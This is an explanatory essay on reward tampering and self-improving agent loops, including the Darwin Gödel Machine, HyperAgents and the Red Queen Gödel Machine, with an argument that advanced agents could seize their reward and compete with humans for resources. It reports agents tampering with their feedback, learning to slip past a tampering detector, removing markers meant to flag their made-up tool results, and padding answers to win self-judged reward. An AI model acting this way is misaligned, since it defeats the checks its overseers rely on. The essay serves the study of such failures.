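Suppose there are two actions, "work", which deserves a rating of 1, and "tamper", which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next rating. The agent chooses each half the time. With ordinary approval, work receives 1 and tampering receives 10, so training favours tampering. With decoupled approval, the agent has tampered half the time whichever action it asks about, which adds 5 on average to both ratings. Work then averages 6 and tampering 5, so the difference is still 1 and training favours work.

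The proof generalises this example. A policy-gradient method, a common way to train such agents, changes the policy in proportion to the rating multiplied by ∇log π(k), where π(k) is the probability of the action k that the agent asked about. If δ(k) is the honest rating and c the amount added by tampering, the average change is

E[(δ(k) + c) · ∇log π(k)] = E[δ(k) · ∇log π(k)] + E[c] · E[∇log π(k)]

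The last term splits into a product because the action taken, which determines c, is independent of k. The second factor is always zero because the action probabilities add up to 1. On average, then, training changes the policy just as it would if tampering were impossible.

Uesato and colleagues tested decoupled approval in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. The distance between two blocks stores the feedback, and an agent can corrupt it by pushing the blocks. A standard reinforcement learner tampered in 78% of episodes and earned an average of 1.0 from apples. The policy-gradient agent with decoupled approval tampered in 6% and earned 13.7. A reference agent that received its true rewards directly, and so could gain nothing by moving the blocks, also disturbed them in 6% of episodes.

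Decoupling explains only part of this improvement. An otherwise identical agent that received approval for its own actions tampered in 18% of episodes and earned 13.4. Most of the drop from 78% therefore seems to come from using approval without planning ahead, because such an agent tampers when it happens to pass the blocks but doesn't seek them out.

They also tried detecting tampering and punishing it. They trained a detector that caught all the tampering by an agent set aside to test it, then trained a new agent with a penalty whenever the detector fired. The new agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time. It tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% it did so without the detector ending the episode. This is good evidence for removing the incentive instead, at least where an agent can practise against the detector.

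The guarantee depends on tampering adding the same amount to every rating, which Uesato and colleagues think is too strong an assumption for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise only their own rating. Self-improvement loops can easily produce such actions. For example, a line of code that records a score of 1.0 for the version containing it doesn't raise the scores of competing versions. The GenProg mutant that deleted the target files breaks the assumption in another way, because it gave every program a perfect score, which removed the differences between good and bad programs.

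The supervisor's ratings must also be accurate. In the experiments, a network trained with access to the true rewards provided the ratings, but a human supervisor would often have to judge the consequences of actions the agent never took.

### The argument that advanced agents will tamper anyway

These designs assume that people can give an agent the right objective. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an agent that learns its goal from rewards will face an ambiguity that ordinary data can't resolve.

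"Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward" describes a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent's past rewards match both the number on the box and the number the camera sees, so it can't tell which of the two determines its reward. To find out, it can hold a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. It will receive a reward of 1, and from then on its best plan is to keep the card there.

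The full argument has six assumptions. The first four lead to tampering:

- The agent is at least as good as a human at thinking up hypotheses about its environment.
- It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally.
- It has no strong built-in bias against the camera hypothesis.
- Testing the two hypotheses costs it little.

The other two assumptions lead from tampering to catastrophe. One is that an agent with enough possible actions can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out. The other is that a sufficiently advanced agent can beat less capable opponents if winning is possible. An agent that wants to keep its card in place for as long as possible can always use more resources to guard it, so it competes with people for them. In an article in The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner would probably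 be incompatible with human survival. Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* assigns a probability to each assumption and arrives at a risk of existential catastrophe above 35%.

Critics often reply that trained agents need not pursue reward at all. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour came before a reward, so the resulting network might aim to win games or write tidy code rather than to maximise the reward signal. Likewise, a person can predict that a drug would feel better than anything else in life and still refuse it because taking it would change what they care about. Cohen discusses this objection in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

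A defender of the argument can answer that it doesn't require the agent to value reward for its own sake. An agent that treats reward as evidence of what counts as success, and then pursues success, reaches the same plan. Whether training produces such agents is an empirical question, and experiments with models that aim to please their grader have some bearing on it.

Tampering is less likely to lead to catastrophe if the agent plans only a short time ahead, because it then has little reason to guard its reward forever. Cohen and colleagues discuss this idea and several others, including imitating people, avoiding risk and "quantilization", which means choosing at random among fairly good actions instead of taking the best one, and they have concerns about each. The results of Uesato and colleagues are modest evidence that short horizons help, but their agents relied on a supervisor who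 had already worked out the long-term consequences.

The argument applies best to agents that plan far ahead and learn their goal from reward as they act. A language model with fixed weights doesn't fit that description well, though it fits better inside a self-improvement loop that includes its past scores in the prompt and prompts it for an edit that will score higher.

### Motive and selection

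All these designs address an agent's motives, so they don't constrain an outer loop that chooses between agents. An evolutionary search can select tampering even if no agent in it intends to tamper, as GenProg's blind mutations showed.

Uesato and colleagues saw part of this problem. They found that one of their algorithms could settle on tampering if they left out a correction for how often it asked about each action, even though it learned from the same feedback. They warn that a system's objective can be hard to determine when several optimisation processes run at different speeds and optimise different measures. This clearly applies to a self-improvement loop, where the agent tries to improve some code within each run and the search compares recorded scores across many runs.

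Suppose every agent in a loop is correctable and has no reason to tamper with its score. One agent rewrites some error handling and accidentally makes the scoring code count crashed tests as passes. Its score goes up, so the search keeps it, and later versions inherit the bug. Wang and colleagues find that tampering edits in real runs often persist in the ancestry of the best agent.

Good motives can make such edits rarer, but fewer than about 1 in 300,000 proposals could contain one if the chance of even one in 3,000 independent proposals is to stay below 1%. Programmers with no wish to cheat probably make mistakes in scoring code more often than that.

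Selection can also undo the agent's motives if the loop can change prompts or weights. Suppose 1 version in 100 has lost its safeguard and tampers half the time, while the others tamper by accident once in 10,000 times. About 98% of the versions that tamper will then lack the safeguard, so if selection favours tampering, the next parent will almost certainly lack it too.

The same principle can be applied one level up, to the loop that tests each new version. If the loop uses the new version's own scoring code, it evaluates the future with u_(t+1), as the hedonistic agent does, even if every agent inside the loop is realistic. The designers can make the loop use the scoring code from before the change, so that an edit to the scoring code can't raise the score of the version that made it. This is current-reward-function optimisation applied to the search, and it has the same gap, because a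 version may still falsify the results that go into the scoring code. Something outside the versions' control also has to enforce the rule, or a later edit can remove it.

The defender can add that motive matters most for the kinds of tampering that are hardest to catch. An accidental edit is usually crude, such as recording a perfect score, while an agent with a reason to tamper can spread a change over several files and test whether anyone notices. This argument has limits, because Charles Ofria's self-copying programs evolved to get past his tests without any motive. Still, a barrier around the evaluator is easier to build if it only has to stop accidental edits, and not also a capable planner looking for a way through.

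## Search widely and score against a fixed outside test

Researchers who build evolutionary self-improvers let the system rewrite its agent freely, but rely on a benchmark outside the editable code to score every version. The system doesn't have to prove that a change is an improvement. If the changed agent still works, it joins an archive of agents, and its score determines how often the search builds on it.

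Judging self-modifications by evidence is older than language models. Ren and colleagues point to Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm of the 1990s, which undid a learner's changes to itself unless they had led to a lasting increase in reward. The newer systems add an archive of earlier versions. A hill climber modifies only its best version, so it gets stuck when the next advance takes two changes and the first one alone lowers the score. A search with an archive can keep the weaker intermediate version and return to it later.

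### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts from one deliberately simple coding agent. The agent consists of a language model with fixed weights and two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. The system then repeats a five-stage cycle that produces a new agent each time.

It first picks a parent from the archive. Let α be the share of benchmark tasks an agent has solved and n the number of its children that can still edit code. The agent's weight in the draw is

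w = 1/(1 + exp(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The first factor favours high scores and the second favours agents that the search has rarely tried. For example, an agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children has a weight of 0.10. An agent that solves only 30% but has no children has a weight of 0.12, so the search is slightly more likely to pick it.

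In the second stage, diagnosis, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a software issue, like a user's feature request. In the third stage, the parent receives this issue as an ordinary coding task, except that the code to change is its own.

The system then tests the new agent in stages to save money, since running one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks costs about $350. SWE-bench is a benchmark of real issues from Python projects, and an agent solves a task if its fix passes tests it can't see. Every new agent first gets 10 tasks to check that it can still edit code. If it can, it gets 50 more. If it solves over 40% of these 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive, it gets another 140. The extra tasks matter because an agent can easily reach the top two by luck on 60 tasks, where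 a score of 40% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. On all 200 tasks, the standard error is about 3.5 points.

In the last stage, the system adds the new agent to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. About half of the agents generated on SWE-bench met this condition.

The agents can't change the archive, the rule for choosing parents or the benchmark, but some information about the benchmark still reaches them. The diagnosing model sees the hidden tests for the failed task and their results, and its advice shapes the next agent, so it could in principle pass on the answers. It is instructed to suggest improvements that would help with any project, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues found no hard-coded solutions when they read the logs and code changes. This is some reassurance, but reviewers could miss a leak that withholding the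 tests would have prevented.

### How much of the gain comes from self-improvement

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the starting agent. The researchers ran a separate search on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, where the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The agents used models available in early 2025, mainly Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, and their scores are low by current standards. The comparison between versions of the search is more informative than the scores themselves.

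| Version of the search | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, no search | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent writes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, the latest working agent is the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the starting agent wrote every edit, the system could still search but could not get better at searching. This version achieved 19 of the 30 percentage points that the full system gained on SWE-bench. Self-improvement in the strict sense, where a better agent writes better edits, therefore accounts for at most the remaining 11. Its contribution may be smaller, because the full system also spent more, at about $22,000 per SWE-bench run compared with about $10,000 for this version.

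Removing the archive cut the score to 23.0%, almost eliminating the gain. But this version is a weak baseline, because it always builds on its latest working agent, even after a change that made it worse. A more sensible alternative, always building on the best agent so far, reached 39.7%. The archive therefore seems to help, though by less than the drop to 23.0% suggests. Zhang, Hu and colleagues report repeat runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so chance could explain part of the other differences.

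The changes are the sort a human programmer might make. The agents learned to view files by line and to replace a piece of text without rewriting the whole file. They also began making several attempts at a task and asking a second model to choose the best. Two ancestors of the final SWE-bench agent, from iterations 4 and 56, scored worse than their parents, and a search that kept only improvements would have discarded both.

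The choice of parents also affects how a false score would spread. Suppose the archive holds 20 accurately scored agents that each solve 40% of their tasks and have one working child, and a new agent gets a false score of 99%. Under the rule above, the new agent has a 27% chance of being the next parent, whereas a rule that always picks the top scorer would choose it every time. If its first child inherits the false score, the chance that one of the two is the next parent rises to 36%. The archive slows the spread but doesn't prevent it, and an agent with the false score would still be chosen if someone picks the top scorer at the end. A false score of exactly 100% would be less dangerous during the search, because the system never picks an agent with a perfect score as a parent. This is probably a side effect of a rule meant for agents with nothing left to improve.

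Every agent runs in a sandbox with a time limit, and the archive records each change. Zhang, Hu and colleagues report no harmful behaviour in the agents, although in a side experiment one agent removed the markers meant to detect its made-up tool results.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent with a higher benchmark score will also be better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested this assumption and found only weak support for it. They compared each agent's score with the best score that any of its descendants achieved. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 0.44 for the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), an earlier system that edits its own full codebase (*Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, 2026) and always modifies its best agent so far.

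Their alternative borrows a term from biology. A clade is an ancestor together with all its descendants, and an agent's clade metaproductivity (CMP) is the quality to expect from the best agent in its clade when the search ends:

CMP(a) = E[ U(best agent in the clade of a at the end) ]

Here U is the share of tasks an agent solves. Nobody can know this value during the search, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it by pooling all the test results in the clade so far:

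estimated CMP(a) = successes in the clade / (successes + failures in the clade)

Suppose agent A solves 12 of 20 tasks and its two children solve 9 each, while agent B solves 10 and its two children solve 13 each. A scores higher than B, but A's clade succeeds in 30 of 60 trials (50%) and B's succeeds in 36 (60%). The Huxley-Gödel Machine is therefore more likely to modify B.

The pooled figure should predict better because it includes evidence of what happened when the agent modified itself, which is the ability being estimated, and because it uses more trials, so luck affects it less. The search also gives more tests to agents that do well, which pulls the clade's average towards its best members. This is useful because the true CMP depends only on the best agent.

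The system creates a new agent only while the number of agents is no greater than N^0.6, where N is the number of tests so far. This allows about 16 agents after 100 tests and 55 after 800. Otherwise it runs one existing agent on a single task. It chooses which agent to modify by Thompson sampling, a standard way of balancing promising options against uncertain ones. It draws a random value for each agent from a probability distribution based on its clade's successes and failures, then picks the agent with the highest value. An agent whose clade has few results has a wide distribution, so it is sometimes chosen, while one whose clade has many failures rarely is. The distributions narrow as the budget runs out, so the search increasingly favours the clades that look best. The system chooses which agent to test in the same way, but uses only each agent's own results, so it runs few tests on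 agents that fail early.

The estimate correlated at 0.78 with the best descendant's score on the SWE-bench tasks and at 0.63 on Polyglot. The other two systems' correlations on Polyglot were 0.38 and 0.27. Wang, Piękos and colleagues left out the branch that contained the best descendant, so that the answer wouldn't count as part of the prediction. These correlations give more weight to agents with more test results. Without the weighting, the lead on SWE-bench is smaller, at 0.51 against 0.44 for SICA, but the lead on Polyglot is larger.

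They then ran all three systems from the same starting agent, with 800 tests each. On the 60 SWE-bench tasks, where the starting agent solved 40%, the Huxley-Gödel Machine found an agent that solved 56.7%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3% and SICA 50.0%, though SICA ran into repeated errors before using half its budget. These percentages correspond to 34, 32 and 30 tasks solved, so the differences in accuracy are small. The difference in time is clearer, with the Huxley-Gödel Machine using 517 CPU-hours against 1,231 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, and 347 against 2,385 on Polyglot. Part of this saving comes from running modifications and tests in parallel. In a larger run, with 8,000 tests on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the Huxley-Gödel Machine improved an agent based on GPT-5 mini from 53.2% to 61.4%.

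### What the theorem says about the Gödel machine

Wang, Piękos and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified setting, anyone who knew the true CMP of every agent could implement Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. In this setting, only the final agent's performance counts, the budget is known and finite, each self-modification uses exactly one unit of it, and proofs use none. The machine has a complete set of axioms, including a full description of the utility function. Trials are repeatable, meaning an agent's expected result on a task doesn't depend on when the test happens or what came before it.

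In the proof, the machine has a parent and a new child at each step and must choose which one to modify next. It can't go back to older versions, so every later agent will descend from the one it chooses. The expected value of choosing an agent is therefore its CMP, the expected quality of the agent that the machine will finally select from that agent's clade. Someone who knows both CMPs can make the same choice as an ideal proof searcher, which is to take the agent with the higher CMP and keep the parent if they are equal.

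The theorem explains why it makes sense to estimate CMP, but it doesn't show that the Huxley-Gödel Machine comes close to the Gödel machine. The system uses a pooled average of past results in place of the true value, and the theorem doesn't limit the error. The theorem also assumes that proofs use no resources, which removes much of the original problem, since Schmidhuber's machine had to weigh the time it spent searching for proofs against the reward it could have earned.

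The assumption of repeatable trials also rules out some kinds of tampering. An agent that deletes the benchmark's answer files violates the assumption, because the deletion changes the results of every later test. An agent that reliably records a success for itself satisfies it, but the theorem then applies to those false successes as if they were real. Pooling results reduces ordinary noise, but it can also let one agent's false results raise the estimates for others. If a descendant of agent A in the earlier example falsely records 60 successes in 60 trials, A's clade rises from 50% to 75% and overtakes B's. The search will then favour the agent that tampered and all its ancestors.

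### Making the improver editable

Clade statistics help the search find agents that are good at improving themselves. But in the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the diagnosis step that determines what to improve, and the agents can't change it. The design also relies on coding being both the task and the means of self-modification. Getting better at fixing bugs should make an agent better at editing itself, which probably wouldn't be true of getting better at writing poetry.

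*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes both restrictions by putting two agents into one editable program. The task agent does the work, and the meta-agent modifies the program, including its own code. Initially, the task agent makes only a single call to a language model, and the meta-agent's only instruction is to modify any part of the codebase. The meta-agent can read the archive, past evaluations and the number of iterations remaining. The outer search works much like the Darwin Gödel Machine's.

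The researchers ran the system five times on each problem and report medians with 95% confidence intervals. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 0.084 to 0.267 (0.231 to 0.280). This improvement is similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's, although the researchers had not tailored the new system to coding.

A single search then covered two other kinds of task. One was to predict whether a machine-learning conference had accepted or rejected a paper. Accuracy on unseen papers rose from 0.0 to 0.710 (0.590 to 0.750). The first agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format, and guessing would have scored about 0.5, so a better baseline is an existing AI reviewer, which scored 0.630. The other task was to write reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. The agents practised on rewards for walking forward, and the final test asked for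 a reward that would make the robot raise its torso as high as possible. Scores rose from 0.060 to 0.372 (0.355 to 0.436), compared with 0.348 for a standard reward function. The best agents usually taught the robot to jump.

The original Darwin Gödel Machine had a median score of zero on both tasks. When people rewrote its diagnosis step for the new tasks, it scored 0.590 on papers and 0.348 on rewards, and no longer differed statistically significantly from HyperAgents. The editable meta-agent thus did roughly as well as human customisation. With the meta-agent frozen in its initial form, HyperAgents scored 0.0 on papers and 0.213 on rewards, significantly worse than the full version.

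To test whether the system had learned something general about improvement, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues moved the evolved programs to a new problem, grading solutions to mathematics Olympiad questions. They froze the meta-agent and gave it 50 iterations to produce a better task agent. Programs from earlier HyperAgents runs improved the score by 0.630, while the initial program and programs from the customised Darwin Gödel Machine improved it by 0.0. Moving only the evolved meta-agent gave an improvement of 0.620, and moving only the evolved task agent gave 0.100, so nearly all the benefit came from the meta-agent, which writes the edits.

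This is the best evidence so far that such a loop can improve its own ability to improve, but it has limits. The starting agent again scored zero because of its output format, so part of the 0.630 gain came from learning to answer in the right format. When the researchers let the meta-agent keep changing over a 200-iteration search, programs with earlier experience reached 0.640 and those without it reached 0.610, which is not a significant difference. Earlier experience sped up progress but may not have raised the level the system could reach. Iterations are also an imperfect measure of effort, because an evolved agent may call the language model more often in each one.

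The evolved meta-agents had written their own tools to track scores and store notes on what had worked. In one case, the system detected that its paper reviewer was accepting 99% of papers, with 49% accuracy, and corrected it, which raised its accuracy to 63%. The meta-agents' notes are inside the editable program, so a false entry could mislead a meta-agent about what to try next. It would not directly change which agents become parents, because the search chooses them using scores from the outside evaluator.

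### Loops that improve something else

Some systems use a similar search to improve programs other than themselves. AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, maintains a population of programs that each encode a possible solution to a problem. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how language models mutate these programs and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, measures their fitness. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to computing on encrypted data, adds that only correct, high-ranking programs return to the population. To keep the population varied, AlphaEvolve uses techniques such as evolving separate groups in parallel or preserving the best program of each type.

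AlphaEvolve's users describe the problem in words and provide a starting program. The system cannot modify the evaluation function, as *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) notes in its study of how mathematicians use it. Some users limit it further. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) applies AlphaEvolve to a problem in algebraic geometry. There, the search could rewrite only one marked function, while the surrounding simulation and scoring code stayed the same. Even so, the paper warns that the meaning of any function the search finds depends on the test cases, penalties, tie-breaking rules and stopping criteria.

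Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a simpler design called autoresearch in 2026. A coding agent tries to improve the script that trains a small language model. Each training run lasts exactly five minutes, and the score is the number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of text it wasn't trained on, so lower is better. The agent saves each better version of the script to a separate branch of the project's history, according to Karpathy's announcement, which is quoted in Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*. The agent may change the model's architecture and almost everything else about training, but it may not change the evaluation or a second file, which prepares the data. A person writes and revises instructions in a third file.

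The fixed time limit prevents a new version from scoring better simply by training for longer. However, a change that improves the score in a five-minute run might not help in a run of several weeks.

In these two designs, the program that wins doesn't write the next edit. If AlphaEvolve selects a program that exploits a flaw in the scorer, later programs may copy the trick, but the language models that propose changes remain the same. A self-improving agent that wins with a similar trick may also write its own successors, so a fault in its judgement can affect every later edit. Good changes compound for the same reason, which is why researchers build such agents. The distinction could disappear quite easily. Zhang, Hu and colleagues would like future agents to rewrite the training scripts for their own models, which would turn something like autoresearch into a self-improvement loop.

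### Where the builders draw the line

| System | May edit | May not edit | What writes the next edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own code, including its prompts, tools and workflow | Model weights, diagnosis step, choice of parents, archive, benchmark | An agent from the archive |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The agent's own code | Model weights, rules for choosing what to modify or test, benchmark | An agent from the archive |
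| HyperAgents | The task agent and the meta-agent, including memory and control flow | Underlying model, evaluator, task data, number of iterations and, in the main experiments, choice of parents | An evolved meta-agent |
| AlphaEvolve | The program or part of a program that the user marks | Evaluator, AlphaEvolve itself | Fixed language models |
| autoresearch | The training script for a small model | Data preparation, evaluation, training time | A fixed coding agent |

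The third column lists what the designers meant to keep out of reach, but an agent may defeat the evaluator without editing it, as the GenProg mutant showed. HyperAgents therefore runs generated code in containers with a restricted workspace and no general access to outside networks. It also hides the final test tasks from both agents. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this prevents direct leaks of the test but doesn't stop an agent from gaming the tasks that guide the search.

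They also acknowledge that this barrier, which fixes the choice of parents and the evaluation, makes the experiments safer and more stable but limits how fully the system can modify itself. Over time, they want to expand what the system can modify to include the evaluation, the computing environment and eventually the hardware. Zhang, Hu and colleagues raise the more cautious possibility of giving future systems an unmodifiable part that can evaluate the rest and halt it. Lenat's protected layer in EURISKO was an early version of that idea, though he built it to stop the program from damaging itself.

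The one direct test of moving the boundary showed no benefit. In an extra experiment, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues let HyperAgents rewrite the rule for choosing parents, starting from random choice. In every run, the system soon rediscovered a standard method that adds a bonus for agents with few children. It averaged 0.491 on papers and robot rewards, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the researchers' fixed rule. None of these differences is statistically significant, and a search starting from the researchers' rule might have improved on it. But the experiment gives no reason to think that a fixed rule for choosing parents was holding the system back.

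The case against a fixed evaluator is somewhat stronger. HyperAgents stops improving within a few hundred iterations, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues suspect the unchanging tasks and scoring may be responsible. They propose letting the tasks and evaluators change along with the agents, which would lose some of the protection a fixed outside test provides.

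## Let the evaluator improve along with the agent

A fixed test stops guiding a search once the best agents pass nearly all of it, because their scores are then too close to show which is better. Many tasks also have no test; a new research paper, for example, has no answer key. But conferences have accepted or rejected many papers, so developers can build an AI reviewer, check its judgments against those decisions, and use it to score a system that writes papers.

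If that reviewer never changes, the system ends up optimising for its approval. In one search that Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) ran with a fixed reviewer in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, the reviewer was accepting all 75 of the writer's validation papers by the end. The same reviewer agreed with human decisions on only 78% of human-written papers, so its perfect acceptance rate is weak evidence that the writing was good. Once every paper is accepted, the search also can't improve its score any further.

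Their solution is to let the search improve the reviewer as well as the writer. The name refers to biologist Leigh Van Valen's 1973 Red Queen hypothesis that each species must keep adapting because its competitors do.

### How the Red Queen Gödel Machine works

Each entry in the archive contains task agents and a meta-agent, as in HyperAgents, plus evaluators that the meta-agent can also edit. Like the Huxley-Gödel Machine, the search chooses which agent to modify based on how well that agent's descendants perform.

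The system divides the search into epochs. During each epoch, a frozen copy of one evaluator grades every task agent, so all the grades follow the same standard. Meanwhile, the search produces new evaluators and tests them on a ground-truth anchor, a fixed set of cases with objective or human labels. The anchor for paper reviewers is 100 papers, half accepted by conferences and half rejected. For proof graders, it is 100 proofs with human grades.

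When the epoch ends, a challenger replaces the frozen evaluator only if it has a better anchor score. If an evaluator has judged S cases correctly and F incorrectly, its score is the 5th percentile of the distribution Beta(1 + S, 1 + F), a value that its true success rate probably exceeds. A challenger with 5 correct out of 5 gets 0.61, while an incumbent with 80 out of 100 gets 0.73 and keeps its place.

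After replacing an evaluator, the system erases every result the old one influenced and keeps the rest, such as results from running a benchmark's tests. Suppose a lenient reviewer accepted 18 of writer A's 20 papers, and its stricter successor accepts 10 of writer B's 20. A would look better on the combined records, even if the new reviewer would accept only 6 of A's papers. Erasure removes this advantage, along with any other passes the old reviewer gave by mistake. When Iacob and colleagues turned erasure off, the search kept returning to the same agents, and the system stopped replacing evaluators.

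Regrading everything after each replacement would take a lot of computation, so the new evaluator grades an old agent's saved outputs only if the search returns to that agent. The gap between checkpoints also doubles each time, so even if every checkpoint led to regrading all earlier results, the total would be at most twice the number of evaluations in the search.

### What the replacement rule guarantees

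Let Q(e) be evaluator e's true score on the anchor and b(e) the system's estimate of it. Suppose every estimate is within η of the true score. The system picks the evaluator with the highest estimate, so

Q(new) ≥ b(new) − η ≥ b(old) − η ≥ Q(old) − 2η

The first and last steps rely on the accuracy of the estimates, and the middle step relies on the new evaluator having the highest estimate. If η is 0.03 and the old evaluator scores 0.80, the new one scores at least 0.74. If the system tests every candidate on the whole anchor, η is zero and each replacement raises the true anchor score.

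The bound covers a single replacement, so ten in a row could lose as much as 20η, or 0.6 in this example. The bound also holds only if every candidate's estimate is accurate, and the largest error tends to grow with the number of candidates.

A more serious limitation is that Q measures only agreement with the anchor's labels. A reviewer may do well on 100 conference papers and badly on the papers that the search produces. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) uses tasks with a time limit to show how such a gap can widen over many rounds. Each accepted change can raise the time-limited score while the score without a limit falls. The paper recommends occasionally retesting with a larger time budget.

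Nor does the bound apply to the agents being graded. A better reviewer doesn't guarantee a better writer.

### Results with and without a changing evaluator

The main comparison is with a version of HyperAgents that uses the Huxley-Gödel Machine's search and keeps its evaluators fixed.

| Task | Measure | Fixed evaluators | Red Queen Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (long software tasks) | Held-out tasks solved | 75.0% | 82.1% |
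| Polyglot | Held-out tasks solved | 69.9% | 71.7% |
| Writing papers | Papers accepted by four AI reviewers | 21.8% | 40.5% |
| Writing Olympiad proofs | Mean grade out of 7 from three AI graders | 3.73 | 4.33 |

Both searches used the two coding benchmarks' tests, and the Red Queen Gödel Machine also had a code reviewer that graded each patch. The machine led the baseline by only two of 28 tasks on DeepSWE and three of 166 on Polyglot. Each kind of search ran only once per benchmark, so chance could easily explain both leads. The DeepSWE baseline wasn't short of tokens, though, since it found its best coder after 429 million and did not improve on it in another 2.1 billion.

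It is also doubtful that the reviewer's grades produced the DeepSWE lead. Iacob and colleagues compared each verdict with the test result for the same patch and found that every reviewer before the last had approved nearly everything, including over 80% of the patches that failed. The winning coder appeared while those reviewers were in use, when the grades gave the search almost no information. Each of the three replacements by then had raised the reviewer's anchor score, but that did not make the reviewers useful on the search's own patches.

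A more plausible explanation is that work on the reviewer also helped the coder, because 83% of the accepted code changes affected either code shared by the two roles or both roles directly. The final reviewer was more discriminating than earlier ones. Among patches that both it and an earlier reviewer had judged, it accepted 19% of the failing ones, compared with 85% for its predecessors. But it also accepted only 47% of the working patches, down from 89%.

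The improvement in paper writing is much larger. Using about as many search tokens as the baseline, the new system found a writer that had 38.8% of its papers accepted. The 40.5% figure comes from a writer that took about five times as many tokens to find. All four reviewers, including the three that had not evolved alongside it, accepted more of its papers than of the baseline's. Excluding the co-evolved reviewer, the average acceptance rate still rises from about 26% to 44%.

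On proofs, the new system scored 3.73, the same as the baseline, when it favoured all-round ability. It reached 4.33 only with a specialist that took four times as many tokens to find. Without the co-evolved grader, the specialist scored 4.03, about the same as a pipeline designed by people (4.08). In a separate comparison on 548 human-graded proofs, the full system's best grader agreed with the human grade on 67.3%, while a grader from a search with a fixed evaluator agreed on 65.7%. The difference is well within the margin of error.

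A search can also change the tasks and keep the scoring rule nearly the same. On the robot task from the HyperAgents experiments, Iacob and colleagues gradually put larger obstacles in the robot's path during the search. All five searches with obstacles produced a robot that jumped in the final test, compared with three of five without them, and the mean score rose from 0.306 to 0.365. This is modest evidence for changing the test, and the method involves no learned judge.

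### Correcting a lenient reviewer

The fixed-evaluator search also produced a reviewer that was too lenient toward AI-written papers, accepting them at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones. The anchor could not reveal this because it contained only human-written papers.

To correct it, Iacob and colleagues added an adversarial pool. When a new reviewer takes over, the machine-written papers that the old one had accepted go into the pool, and later candidates earn credit for rejecting them:

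score = ½ × (accuracy on accepted human papers) + ¼ × (accuracy on rejected human papers) + ¼ × (share of the pool rejected)

The search then selected a reviewer whose instructions included a warning not to be swayed by fluent writing. This reviewer accepted 29–31% of the machine-written papers and 32% of the human-written ones. Its accuracy on human-written papers was 80%, compared with 84% for the reviewer it replaced.

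Equal acceptance rates don't show that the reviewer is fair, because nobody knows how many of the machine-written papers deserved acceptance. Accepting any machine-written paper in the pool counts as a mistake, so a reviewer could also do well by recognising machine-written prose and rejecting it whatever its quality.

The pool also weakens the guarantee. Its contents change at each replacement, so successive reviewers are scored on different objectives. The possible loss therefore grows from 2η to 2η + δ, where δ is the largest amount by which the change can alter any reviewer's score. When the pool counts for a quarter of the total score, δ can be as large as 0.25.

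### Training on the model's own verdicts

Self-rewarding training lets the evaluator change without tying it to a fixed standard. A model answers questions and judges its own answers, and training makes it more likely to give the answers it approved. If the judge uses the model's current weights, it changes with every update.

Letting the evaluator improve along with the agent can work well at first. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) rewarded a small model according to how likely it was to say "Yes" when asked whether its own answer was correct. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching a model trained with the true answers. With further training, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to fill its solutions with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that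 this is the correct answer".

Averaging the verdicts of four models didn't prevent the collapse, but showing the judge the true answer in 1% of cases largely did, with only a slight loss of accuracy. This is probably the most direct evidence for using an anchor, and it suggests a small one can be enough when answers are easy to check.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) found a similar gap in a model that had to answer without writing out its reasoning. After two rounds of training on its own verdicts, the model approved 94% of its answers, up from 72%, while its true accuracy stayed near 20%. A control trained on the true answers showed no such inflation. The wrong answers also fooled models from other families, and a panel that required three different models to agree still accepted 55% of them.

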